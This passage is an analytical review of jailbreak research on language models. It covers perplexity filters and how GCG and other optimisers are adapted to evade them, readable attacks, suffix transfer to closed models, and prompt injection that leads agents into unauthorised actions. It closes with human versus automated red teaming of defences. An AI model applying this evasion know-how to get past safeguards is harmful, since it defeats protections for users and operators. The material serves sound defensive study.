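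Alon and Kamfonas collected about 175,000 ordinary prompts, and some had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, so a filter based on perplexity alone would wrongly flag them. Many of the prompts with very high scores were single words or short phrases, particularly ones with foreign words, mathematics, program code or spelling mistakes, whereas a prompt with a GCG suffix is fairly long. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. On test data it flagged 355 of 359 GCG prompts, not counting those with exclamation marks. It flagged none of 23 human-written jailbreaks, which had perplexity similar to that of normal text.

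Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, set the threshold of a perplexity filter at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, so that every plain harmful request would pass. When they tested the filter with GCG prompts on five open models, no prompt passed on four of them and 1% passed on the fifth. A windowed version, which scored ten tokens at a time, stopped every prompt.

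An attacker who knows about the filter can search for suffixes that get past it. Jain and colleagues tested this by giving GCG a combined loss,

(1 − α) × L(target) + α × L(perplexity)

where α sets how much low perplexity counts. At α = 0.1, almost every prompt passed the filter that averages over the whole prompt, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. By then the attack succeeded about as often as the plain request with no suffix. Shorter suffixes did better. With the same α, cutting the suffix from 20 tokens to ten raised the average success rate from 32% to 52%, and the share passing a ten-token window from 17% to 32%. Jain and colleagues concluded that the optimisers of the time could not achieve low perplexity and a jailbreak together, and left open whether a better one could.

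These results encouraged the view that unreadable attacks matter little outside the laboratory. Papers proposing readable attacks, including AdvPrompter, routinely note that a perplexity filter can easily stop GCG. Boreiko and colleagues (2024) wrote in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that perplexity had become "a de facto constraint that attacks must satisfy".

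A perplexity filter does nothing about readable attacks, so a provider that relies on one has dealt with only unreadable prompts. *Breaking the Assumptions* reports a test of one such filter on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreaks at five thresholds. The perplexity detector never fired, and 346 successful jailbreaks passed. A separate rule based on token ratios caught 803 records. The study doesn't count this as a design flaw, since the filter's inventors had said that it would fail on prompts written by people.

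### Attacks that search under the filter

Jain and colleagues adapted one attack to their filter, while Boreiko and colleagues adapted five, including GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and PRS. The AutoDAN they used is Liu and colleagues' genetic algorithm, which evolves hand-written jailbreak templates into new, meaningful variants. PRS puts the request into a long ready-made template and adds a suffix, which it finds by random search, keeping changes that make an affirmative reply more probable.

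Boreiko and colleagues built their filter on a bigram model, with counts from one trillion tokens of text. They objected to using a large language model partly because its scores can't be compared with another model's, and because it is hard to see what caused a high score. A bigram model is essentially a table of how often one token follows another, so anyone can look up which pairs made a prompt suspicious. The team set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They then ran the attacks on 300 HarmBench requests against ten open models, first without the filter and then with the attacks adapted to it. The table gives average success rates over the ten models.

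| Attack | No filter | Adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |

The filter stops GCG and PRS almost completely when the attacks aren't designed to pass it. GCG's average success rate drops from 28% to 0.9%. (The paper prints the average as 0.09, which is actually the sum of the ten models' rates.) When GCG searches for prompts that the filter accepts, its success rate recovers to 24%. The filter therefore works well against copied suffixes and attackers who don't know about it, but poorly against attackers who design around it.

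This result appears to conflict with what Jain and colleagues found because the two filters differ. Theirs used a full language model, which scores each token based on all the text before it, while a bigram model only scores neighbouring pairs. A string such as "at the same time of the end to be" would score well because it consists of common pairs, although it means nothing. Adapted GCG suffixes only have to meet this weaker standard, so they can still be gibberish to a person. The experiment establishes that the optimiser does almost as well when it has to avoid very rare word pairs, but not that it does equally well when it has to write meaningful text.

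### Does discrete optimisation beat fluency?

Boreiko and colleagues conclude that attacks based on discrete optimisation, which search directly over tokens, do significantly better than recent attacks that use a language model to write fluent prompts. The averages support this conclusion less well than they first appear to. If it were right, it would give red teams a strong reason to keep using unreadable prompts even where a filter is in place.

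Most of the apparent advantage comes from PRS, at 82%. But a PRS prompt combines a human-readable template with an optimised suffix. The template alone might succeed on many requests, or the suffix might work only because the template has already made the model less likely to refuse. Testing this would require running the template without a suffix, then with an optimised suffix that reads naturally, using the same number of tries. Without those controls, the advantage can be attributed only to the combination. PRS is also evidence that readable and unreadable prompts can work together, which comparing them tends to obscure.

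GCG against AutoDAN is a fairer test, since both are optimisers and only AutoDAN starts from readable text. Here the gap after adaptation is five percentage points, or about 15 requests out of 300 on an average model. AutoDAN does better than GCG on four of the ten models. A fair coin gives six or more heads in ten tosses 38% of the time, so a split of this kind would not be surprising if the two attacks were equally good overall. (The calculation is rough, because some models come from the same families and would tend to fail in similar ways.)

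GCG has a clearer lead over PAIR, 24% to 13%. However, PAIR never uses the target's weights or gradients, so the difference may come from GCG's access to them rather than from readability. All ten targets are also small open models. Their refusal training may leave gaps that a larger commercial model doesn't have, so the attacks could rank differently on a commercial model.

Paulus and colleagues also compared optimised readable text with optimised unreadable text. For the readable text they used the other AutoDAN, by Zhu and colleagues, which builds a fluent suffix token by token, and for the unreadable text they used GCG. They optimised one suffix per method on a set of training requests and tried it on new requests. With one attempt per request, AutoDAN beat GCG on three of six models, lost on two and tied on one. It led by 63% to 37% on Vicuna-7B but trailed by 23% to 29% on the larger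 Vicuna-13B. The judge was a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, so the percentages deserve little trust. Neither this experiment nor the one by Boreiko and colleagues shows a consistent advantage for unreadable text when both kinds of text are optimised.

### What a filter costs ordinary users

The filter's 99.9% pass rate applies only to text like that used to set its threshold. When Boreiko and colleagues gave the filter translated text, it rejected 29.0% of the German translations and 68.7% of the Finnish ones. This is probably because the word-pair counts come mostly from English, so pairs that are normal in Finnish rarely appear in them. Finnish also uses long inflected words where English uses several short ones, which makes any particular sequence rarer. A provider that used this filter worldwide would reject most Finnish messages, while reducing a competent attacker's success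 rate by only a few percentage points.

Even among users writing in English, false alarms can outnumber attacks. Suppose a service receives a million ordinary prompts a day and 100 prompts with GCG suffixes. A filter that passes 99.9% of the ordinary prompts wrongly flags 1,000 of them. If it also catches all 100 attacks, ten out of every eleven flagged prompts are ordinary.

A stricter threshold gives an adapted attack fewer word pairs to work with, but it also rejects more ordinary prompts. In the same example, passing 99% of ordinary prompts instead of 99.9% would raise the number of false alarms from 1,000 to 10,000. Jain and colleagues used stricter thresholds than either of these. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, their whole-prompt filter rejected 6.3% of prompts on average and their windowed filter rejected 8.9%. For one of the five models, the windowed filter rejected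 16%. Jain and colleagues thought that refusing about one ordinary prompt in ten would be untenable. They suggested passing suspicious prompts on to other defences, such as a model that paraphrases them, or using the scores to help identify malicious users.

Choosing the window length involves a similar compromise. In *LatentBreak*, Mura, Piras and colleagues (2025) use a filter that moves a ten-token window along the prompt one token at a time and records the highest perplexity. They set the threshold so that 0.5% of harmless prompts would exceed it. The filter detects GCG suffixes, but also many attacks that rely on long templates or verbose prompts, including ones whose average perplexity is low, because a long text has more places where an odd stretch can occur. Mura and colleagues therefore think earlier evaluations underestimated these filters, since they either ignored perplexity or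 averaged it over the whole prompt.

### Optimisers that aim for readable text

Attackers can also avoid the filter by searching for fluent text from the start. AdvPrompter, the suffix-writing model that Paulus and colleagues trained, includes fluency in its objective. Its suffixes against Vicuna-7B had an average perplexity of 12.0, compared with about 91,000 for GCG and 76 for Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN. On new requests, AdvPrompter succeeded 33% of the time with one attempt and 88% with ten. GCG succeeded 37% and 83% of the time, so the readable suffixes worked about as well on this model.

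Llama-2-7B-Chat was a harder target. AdvPrompter's success rate with one attempt fell to 1%, the same as GCG's with a single suffix for all requests. A second version, first trained on successful suffixes for Vicuna-13B, reached 12.5%. The average perplexity rose from 12.0 to 86.8, and to 158.8 for the second version, even though Paulus and colleagues had given fluency more weight for this model. The search seems to have produced less fluent suffixes when the target was harder to break. If so, fluent attacks on strong models may be harder to find than results on weak models suggest.

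Readable suffixes can also change what a request means, a problem that gibberish largely avoids. In one example from Paulus and colleagues, the suffix turned a request for help with bullying people online into something closer to a request for phrases to watch out for, and the model replied with advice on preventing bullying. The refusal-phrase rule counted this as a successful attack, although the attacker got nothing harmful. Any evaluation of readable attacks therefore has to check whether the reply answers the original request.

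Basani and Zhang (2024), in *GASP*, write readability into the problem as a constraint. With x for the request, e for the suffix and y for the harmful reply, the aim is to

maximise p(y | x + e), subject to p_nat(x + e) ≥ γ

where p_nat is the probability that the prompt belongs to natural language and γ is the lowest acceptable value. Nobody can calculate p_nat exactly, so GASP approximates the constraint by letting a language model write the suffixes. The model first learns from a collection of fluent suffixes for 519 harmful instructions. For each request it then proposes between 20 and 25 candidates. Trying them all on the target would be expensive, so a statistical model estimates from the first few results which candidates look promising, and only those go to the target. The suffix writer finally trains on the outcomes, learning to prefer the suffixes that worked. It needs only black-box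 access to the target.

Basani and Zhang describe GASP as significantly more successful than earlier attacks, but how far this holds depends on the number of attempts. The table gives success rates on two standard sets of requests, as scored by Basani and Zhang's own judge.

| | GCG, 1 attempt | GASP, 1 attempt | GASP, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral 7B, AdvBench** | 66% | 56% | 97% |
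| **Mistral 7B, HarmBench** | 63% | 55% | 72% |
| **Llama 2 7B, AdvBench** | 46% | 24% | 63% |
| **Llama 2 7B, HarmBench** | 31% | 15% | 38% |

With one attempt each, GCG leads in all four rows. GASP overtakes it only with ten attempts, and Basani and Zhang left out ten-attempt rates for GCG because of the cost. On a separate set of 100 requests they wrote themselves, GASP leads GCG with one attempt, by 64% to 37% on Mistral and by 9% to 5% on Llama 2. The stronger argument for GASP is its cost. GCG runs a new search for every prompt, whereas a trained GASP model can write suffixes quickly and cheaply. The GPT-4o experiments cost $2.31 in total, and at least one of ten attempts succeeded for 47% of requests.

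LatentBreak, the attack that Mura and colleagues propose, replaces words in the harmful request instead of adding a suffix or template. It tries up to 20 near-synonyms for each word and keeps a replacement if it moves the target model's internal representation of the prompt closer to that of harmless requests and another model classifies the meaning as unchanged. The result is a short, ordinary-looking sentence. These prompts were about as hard for the sliding-window filter to detect as the original requests. The attack is white-box optimisation, since it needs the target's internal activations, but it produces readable prompts, and anyone who saw only the prompt would have little reason to suspect a computer search.

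Defenders have started to look for other signs. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, start from the observation that fluent attacks can match the whole-prompt perplexity of normal text. Windowed perplexity may still show a spike, but so may an unusual name in a harmless question. Their detector instead follows the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. It uses the system prompt, the fixed instructions that a developer places before the conversation, to learn what level is normal. It then adds up deviations with a standard method called CUSUM. In its usual form, with zₜ for the standardised entropy at token t and k for a small allowance, the running total is

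Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and the alarm goes off when S reaches a set level. Suppose that k is 0.5 and the alarm level is 5. A single token with z = 4 raises the total to 3.5, and normal tokens with z = 0 then bring it back down to zero. A run of tokens at z = 1.5 adds 1 each time and sets off the alarm after five tokens. The method is therefore aimed at suffixes that keep the model slightly uncertain for a long stretch, which the lay summary of the work says ordinary text-quality filters routinely miss. An attack like LatentBreak, which has no suffix, would presumably be harder to catch this way.

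### What "readable" means in these experiments

Most of these papers use perplexity to measure readability, and they often treat the two as the same. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines perplexity as a metric for the "readability and fluency" of a jailbreak prompt. But perplexity measures how well a particular model predicts the text, which can differ sharply from how well a person understands it.

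*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) illustrates the difference with three short sentences scored by GPT-2. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 136.60 and "This film is bad" has 237.38. With one extra letter, "This film is goodd" scores 1,044.97, although every reader would understand it. That is just above the threshold of about 1,000 that Alon and Kamfonas, also using GPT-2, found to be the best single one for catching GCG prompts. The prompts in their data that still ended in 20 exclamation marks scored below 18, because a row of exclamation marks is very easy to predict even though it is meaningless.

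Perplexity also depends on which model scores the prompt and how much of the prompt it scores. Paulus and colleagues used Llama 2 to calculate the perplexity of the suffix alone, given the request. Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2 to score the whole prompt. A figure of 91,000 from the first study and one of 1,000 from the second are therefore on different scales, even though both describe GCG.

Few studies have asked people to judge how readable the prompts are. Basani and Zhang surveyed 52 volunteers, mainly university students, who saw 20 prompts, five from each of four attacks, without knowing which attack had produced them. They picked the prompt they found "most readable or human-like" and the ones that looked most like attempts to get past an AI system's safeguards. GASP's prompts received 79.23% of the choices for readability and AdvPrompter's 16.15%, with GCG and AutoDAN sharing the rest.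 Basani and Zhang describe these as percentages of participants, but no whole number out of 52 gives 79.23%. The figures match 206 and 42 out of 260, which would be the total if each of the 52 people made five choices. Only 10.24% considered GASP's prompts suspicious.

The survey supports the claim that people find GASP's prompts easier to read than those of the other three attacks, but two of those were GCG, whose suffixes are gibberish, and AutoDAN, whose prompts are long and cumbersome. Nobody compared GASP's prompts with ones that real users had written, so the survey doesn't show whether a user would type them, however clear they are. Basani and Zhang say that participants saw no harmful or offensive content, which must have restricted the choice of prompts.

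Whether human judgement matters depends on what the attacker has to get past. Basani and Zhang argue that an unnatural prompt may attract the attention of human moderators as well as automatic filters. Jain and colleagues disagreed in 2023, arguing that there is little value in making an attack look innocent because people don't normally check what goes into a language model. They thought a limit on the attacker's computing budget would be more realistic. They are probably right about attacks on an unattended chatbot, where the only readability that counts is whatever the filter measures. Low perplexity is not enough for a red team that wants to know what a frustrated or malicious customer might type, because a prompt can have low perplexity and still be something a customer wouldn't think of.

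## Experiments on model size, transfer and the strength of the optimiser

GCG can fail against a model for two quite different reasons. There may be no string of the permitted length that would make the model comply, or there may be many such strings that the search never reached. Let e be the share of harmful requests for which a working suffix exists, and f the average chance that the search finds one where it exists. Ignoring the judge's mistakes, the measured rate is

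ASR = e × f

A rate of 4% could result from a thorough search (f = 1) of a model that is vulnerable on 4% of requests, or from a poor search (f = 0.04) of a model that is vulnerable on all of them. When the suffix comes from another model, f also includes the chance that it transfers.

### The 2023 transfer claim and the doubts about it

GCG threatens a closed model only if suffixes optimised on other models also work on it. Zou and colleagues reported in 2023 that such suffixes do transfer. They optimised each suffix on 25 requests and on two or four open models at once, from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, then tested it on 388 new requests. On GPT-4, four suffixes had a combined success rate of 46.9%. The best single suffix reached 34.5%, and requests with no suffix reached 8.0%. The rate on Google's PaLM 2 was 66.0%, but for that model the team generated eight replies to each prompt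 and counted the prompt as successful if any reply was.

Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes did better on OpenAI's models because Vicuna's developers had trained it on replies from ChatGPT. If that is right, the suffixes transferred between related models, which is a weaker result than universal transfer. One of the researchers also spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5. Nearly all of them then succeeded, so small, readable changes worked where the suffix alone had not. Researchers still can't fully explain when suffixes transfer, although *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three statistical properties associated with successful transfer.

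Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search with the same combinations of source models and tested the resulting suffixes on 13 open models. They measured how much each suffix raised the success rate above that of the plain request, so that a suffix got no credit when a model already answered harmful requests. On Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B, the average increase was zero, even though the test used the same 25 requests as the search. The suffixes did transfer to some other models, including Guanaco-7B. Among closed models, they reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little on GPT-4.

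Transfer was poorest to models whose safety training used preferences, through RLHF or a related method, although it also sometimes failed on OpenChat-3.5-7B, which had no such training. Models trained only to imitate example replies were much easier to break. Two of these, Saferpaca-7B and SelfAlign-7B, looked safe in ordinary testing, with harmful replies to 2.1% and 4.8% of plain requests across five benchmarks. But GCG found working suffixes for models of this type more often and in fewer steps than for preference-trained models. This is a good argument for testing with unreadable prompts, since plain requests did not reveal this large difference between the two kinds of training.

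It is less clear how robust the preference-trained models were. Even when Meade and colleagues ran GCG directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, three suffixes raised the success rate by an average of only four percentage points, which they took as evidence that the model was very robust. But when they optimised three suffixes on the 7B and 13B versions together, two had no effect and the third had some. GCG had therefore failed twice to find a suffix with any effect, even though one existed. Meade and colleagues wrote that they were claiming only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

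### Model size and a small search

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG directly on three open models of very different sizes, using AdvBench and 100 GPT-4o-generated requests for harmful code. They repeated each attack ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results. The table gives success rates as judged by GPT-4o, which was much stricter than a rule that checks for refusal phrases.

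| | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AdvBench** | 62.6% | 39.9% | 4.0% |
| **Harmful code** | 66.1% | 63.4% | 12.3% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models resist GCG better, probably because their loss is a more complicated function of the input and so is harder to search. The AdvBench row fits this explanation, but the three models come from three companies and differ in their data and safety training. GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so optimising for an affirmative opening may target the wrong part of the output. Any of these differences, rather than size, could produce the same pattern.

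The results for harmful code also fit poorly with the explanation that size makes the search harder. That effect should appear for both lists of requests, yet the 0.5B and 1B models are within three points on code, which is less than the variation between runs. On GPT-OSS-20B, the rate is three times as high for code as for AdvBench. Tan and colleagues think that models find it harder to recognise harmful intent in a coding task, in which case the cause would be safety training rather than the search.

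The search was also small. It tried 100 candidates at each of 200 steps, or 20,000 in all, about a thirteenth of the number Zou and colleagues used. Tan and colleagues chose these settings to keep the experiment feasible. If larger models need longer searches, a short, fixed-length search will make them look robust. A better test would use several sizes of one model family and lengthen the search on each until the success rate stopped rising. The plain requests shown for comparison had a success rate of about zero, so the 4.0% still means that GCG can get harmful replies out of a 20B model, even with a search this small.

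### Better searches against the same models

Running a better search on the same target is the clearest way to find out whether the original search was weak. In *TACS*, Xiao (2026) kept GCG's method of proposing candidates and changed only how the program chooses which one to keep. Both methods ran for 500 steps with 128 candidates per step, optimising one suffix on 20 HarmBench requests and testing it on 200. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded on 20.5% of requests and TACS on 96.0%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rates were 30.8% and 77.8%.

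At least 96% of the requests to Llama 3 had a working suffix, and GCG's suffix worked on 20.5%, so f, GCG's chance of success where success was possible, was at most 0.205 / 0.96, or about 21%. Someone who tested the model only with GCG might have concluded that it would resist attacks on four out of five requests. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard found a similar gap on Llama 2 in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026), where a search that uses no gradients succeeded on 90.2% of requests and GCG on 43.9%.

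Part of GCG's weakness comes from the loss it minimises. In Xiao's runs, GCG's loss kept falling until the end, but its success rate had largely levelled off by about step 350. TACS had the highest success rate but not always the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in transfer, where success on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the source models continued to fall slowly. They suspected that the suffix was overfitting to the source models.

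A low final loss is therefore poor evidence that a search was thorough, but a loss that is still high and falling when the budget runs out suggests that the search stopped too early.

In *Claudini*, AI agents developed new attack algorithms that achieved an 80% success rate against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing method achieved 47.5%. The older methods reached a lower loss on the single request used for the search but did worse on 40 new requests. *Claudini* argues that any defence should at least withstand automated research of this kind.

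In all of these comparisons, the success rate rose sharply although the target stayed the same. GCG's rates were lower bounds on the models' vulnerability, and for Llama 3 the bound was very loose.

### Where the string goes

Even a search with plenty of computing power usually covers only part of the space of possible attacks. GCG puts its string after the request, following Zou and colleagues. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) also tested it with the string in front, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The better position depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, strings optimised for the front succeeded on 60% of requests, compared with 45% for strings optimised for the end. On Mistral-7B, the end was better, by 94% to 71%.

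Eddoubi and colleagues then moved each finished string to the other end of the request and counted a success if either placement worked. The largest gain was for suffixes from Llama-2-7B-Chat used on Vicuna-7B, where the success rate rose from 24% to 73%. Some increase was to be expected because each string got two attempts. But suffixes from all four other models gained 36 to 49 points on Vicuna when moved to the front, whereas strings optimised for the front gained only 4 to 9 points when moved to the end. Vicuna may simply be bad at refusing a request that follows gibberish, whichever model the gibberish was meant for. Putting random strings in front of the request would test this.

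Their results for DeepSeek's 7B chat model are more relevant to the strength of the search. Suffixes that GCG optimised directly on this model broke 12% of requests, counting success in either placement. Suffixes optimised on Qwen2.5-7B, without any access to the DeepSeek model, broke 27%, and those optimised on Llama 2 broke 25%. The direct search clearly missed many working strings, despite having access to the DeepSeek model's gradients. No string optimised on another model broke more than 1% of requests to Llama 2 in either placement, which agrees with Meade and colleagues' findings.

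### Transfer within and between model families

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives a more detailed picture of transfer, but it tests prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads while working for somebody else, to make the agent take an unauthorised action such as deleting a file. The main obstacle is the agent's ability to tell its user's instructions from other text, rather than its training to refuse harmful requests, so success rates for the two kinds of attack are not interchangeable. Prompt injection is easier to score, however, because a program can check whether the agent took the action.

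Hofer and colleagues used GCG to optimise 15 tokens on each side of a fixed instruction against the small open model Qwen3-4B. They then tested the resulting injections on seven other models, using 20 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Some injections were made for a single combination, while universal injections were made for many.

| Target | Single-task | Universal |
|---|---|---|
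| **Qwen3-4B (source)** | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| **Qwen3-32B** | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| **Qwen3-235B-Thinking** | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| **GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5** | under 2% | under 2% |

The rates for Qwen3-4B are high because the team chose cases in which the attack had worked on that model at least some of the time. Across all 80 combinations in the main experiment, GCG succeeded about 24% of the time. This selection makes the failures on other model families more informative, because they can't be explained by injections that never worked on any model.

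The attacks still succeeded roughly 25–36% of the time on the larger Qwen models, and about 22% of the time on the version that reasons at length. Increasing the model size from 32 billion to 235 billion parameters made almost no difference to the single-task injections, but nearly all of them failed on another company's model. This suggests that a shared origin matters more for transfer than size does, as Zou and colleagues had suspected of Vicuna and ChatGPT. However, Hofer and colleagues used only one source model, and they note that optimising on several at once might improve transfer to other families.

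GCG also appears to have been a weak search in this setting. With random proposals in place of its gradient-based ones, it succeeded about 33% of the time on two groups of tasks, compared with about 25% for the original. Across all 80 combinations, a readable attack did better than standard GCG. TAP, a tree search in which a language model writes the prompts, succeeded 45% of the time on Qwen3-4B with GPT-5 as the attacker.

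But readable injections did not always work on stronger models. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP usually imitated an authority, for example by posing as a system alert, but this rarely worked on GPT-5. The injections that succeeded on GPT-5 instead looked like a normal part of the document or presented the attacker's action as a step in the user's task. Hofer and colleagues also cite a public competition in which 95 attacks that had succeeded against Qwen failed on every closed model.

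### Transfer to newer closed models

The idea that unreadable suffixes transfer to the best closed models is still repeated. The notes to CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, with GCG co-inventor Matt Fredrikson, mention jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The notes don't name the models or give a date, so this may refer to the 2023 results.

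Most of the newer papers on optimised strings still report their best transfer results on GPT-3.5. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reached 82% on that model with a single suffix from Vicuna, but its rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini Flash models remained low. TACS reached 80.2% on GPT-3.5 and 16.7% on GPT-4 with a suffix from Llama 2. With a suffix from Llama 3, it reached only 10.5% on GPT-4, although that suffix had worked on 96% of requests to Llama 3 itself. The better search had improved results on the source model much more than it had improved transfer.

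Using more varied source models may improve transfer. When Nurlanov and colleagues added Llama 3 to their source models, success on GPT-4 rose from 12.2% to 22.0%. These percentages fit a set of 41 requests, which would mean an increase from five successes to nine. *SALSA* (2026), published in November, trains a generator on suffixes from three open model families. It reports success on nearly every request to GPT-3.5 Turbo and some transfer to GPT-4o, and concludes that suffixes share a structure that is not specific to one model. This would be important if it held for current systems, but both of the closed models it tested are old.

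Recent evidence that jailbreaks transfer to newer models comes mainly from readable prompts. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) searches for prompts that are coherent in meaning, and the better of its two versions succeeded on 46.67% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 18.67% to GPT-5. The other methods it tested on GPT-5 all scored zero, but it left out attacks that need white-box access, so it gives no rate for a transferred GCG suffix. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) evolved simulated conversations against the open model GPT-OSS-120B, picked 40 that had received the highest harm score, and sent them unchanged to closed models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Average success on two Claude models was at most 16.2%, lower than on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash.

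These results, together with the rates below 2% that Hofer and colleagues found, suggest that readable prompts now transfer better to closed models than unreadable suffixes do. The comparison is loose because the studies had different goals, requests and judges. A direct test would optimise both kinds of prompt on the same open models, with similar budgets, and then try them on the same closed models.

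Attacks on closed systems can also fail because of a separate filter. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* reports many cases in which the model had apparently started to write the harmful reply before a filter intercepted it. Counting these as failures is correct for the product as a whole, since the attacker got nothing. But they don't show that the model itself would refuse, and the same attacks could succeed if a company offered the model without the filter.

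### What a null result can support

Suppose a developer runs GCG on a new model with 200 requests and none succeeds. If the requests are a random sample, the developer can be 95% confident that the search's true success rate, e × f, is below about 1.5%. Dividing that limit by f gives a limit on e, the share of requests for which a working suffix exists. If f were 0.21, the highest value consistent with Xiao's results on Llama 3, working suffixes could still exist for up to about 7% of requests. If f were 0.05, they could exist for up to about 30%.

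Nobody knows f for a new model, but a developer can test whether the search works. Running it with the same settings on a similar model known to be vulnerable would reveal a search that fails everywhere. Varying the starting point, the position of the string and the algorithm would show whether the result depends on one arbitrary choice. If a stronger search with several times the budget also finds nothing, the evidence that the model is robust becomes considerably stronger, though it is still not proof.

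A null result from standard GCG is still good evidence that an attacker who downloads the published code and runs it with a similar budget will probably fail, and many attackers will do no more than that. It can also support a comparison between two models, if the search had the same chance to succeed on both. Meade and colleagues can reasonably say that preference-trained models were harder for GCG to break than models trained by imitation, even though later searches broke Llama 2 far more often.

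The poor transfer of GCG injections is very weak evidence about how well readable prompts work. In experiments by Hofer and colleagues, injections that GCG had found on open models succeeded less than 1% of the time against GPT-5. TAP, which writes readable prompts and could query GPT-5 directly, succeeded on about 5% of individual attempts, but over four independent runs its universal injections worked at least once for 30% of the combinations of task and goal.

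## Trials of human red teamers against automated attacks

A model that withstands automated attacks may still fail against a person, who can read a refusal, guess what caused it and try something else. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, ran the first large experiment to compare people with automated attacks on the same harmful requests. People succeeded far more often, but the human and automated attacks differed in much more than who wrote the prompts.

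### Professionals against six automated attacks

The team, based mainly at the data company Scale AI, tested four defences with 240 requests from HarmBench. Three were openly available methods applied to Llama 3 8B. RR, also called circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its own internal activity when a reply turns harmful, which often makes it produce gibberish. LAT trains a model to keep refusing while the trainer disturbs its internal activity. DERTA trains a model to switch to a refusal even partway through a harmful answer. The fourth, CYGNET, is a closed model from the security company Gray Swan that also uses circuit breaking.

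Two of the six automated attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, produce unreadable strings. The other four (PAIR, Liu and colleagues' AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and Zero-Shot) produce readable text. GPTFuzzer rewrites existing jailbreak templates, and Zero-Shot uses a language model to write prompts without feedback. All six ran with HarmBench's default settings.

Most of the human red teamers had tested at least three leading language models before those models were released. For each request, one person had up to 30 minutes in an ordinary chat window. If the model answered only part of the request, a second person started over. A reviewer checked each full success, and if the reviewer rejected it, the request went to a third person. The table gives the share of requests on which the human red teamers and the automated attacks each succeeded.

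| | RR | LAT | DERTA | CYGNET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% | 70.4% |
| **Any of the six automated attacks** | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% | 0% (makers' figure) |
| **PAIR** | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% | 0% (makers' figure) |
| **GCG** | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% | 0% (makers' figure) |

On the three open defences, people beat the pooled automated attacks by 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points. Human successes had to pass the stricter checking procedure, so differences in checking don't explain the gap. Readability doesn't explain it either, because people led PAIR, which also writes readable prompts, by 46 to 70 points, almost as much as their lead of 49 to 73 points over GCG.

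Adaptation is a more likely explanation. The red teamers got to know each defence, and in their written comments they compared what worked on one with what failed on another. Nobody tuned the automated attacks to any of the defences. The red teamers also had a time limit but could send unlimited messages, while the automated attacks had a fixed number of steps. Li and colleagues add that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more, so an experiment with equal spending might come out differently. They say their results do not show that human red teaming is superior.

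### A change in the ranking of defences

Automated tests made CYGNET look safer than RR. Its makers had reported a success rate of zero for every attack that works through the model's normal input, while the six automated attacks together broke RR on 8.3% of requests. Human red teamers, however, broke CYGNET on 169 of the 240 requests and RR on 124, a difference too large to attribute to the particular requests in the sample.

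If this reversal is real, a developer who chose between the two defences on automated results would have picked the one that people break more often. But the reversal rests on a single pair of defences, and Li and colleagues never ran the automated attacks on CYGNET. They took the zeros from its makers' paper and warn that their own system prompt may have differed from the makers'. The group of red teamers also varied between defences, and their comments indicate that they worked on RR before CYGNET, so practice may have helped them. Among RR, LAT and DERTA, which Li and colleagues tested both ways, the order is the same for people and for automated attacks.

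The comments also suggest a reason why RR might hold up better against people than its automated results imply. Once RR had produced gibberish, the rest of the conversation was useless and the red teamer had to go back or start again. One red teamer found that a conversation with CYGNET could continue after a refusal. This difference doesn't affect attacks that send only one message.

RR held up better than LAT against both automated attacks and human red teamers, but the automated results were nearly tied. Automated attacks had success rates of 8.3% against RR and 10.0% against LAT, while people broke RR on 51.7% of requests and LAT on 75.4%. When nearly every automated attack fails, the few successes are weak evidence of which defence is stronger.

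### Differences between types of harm

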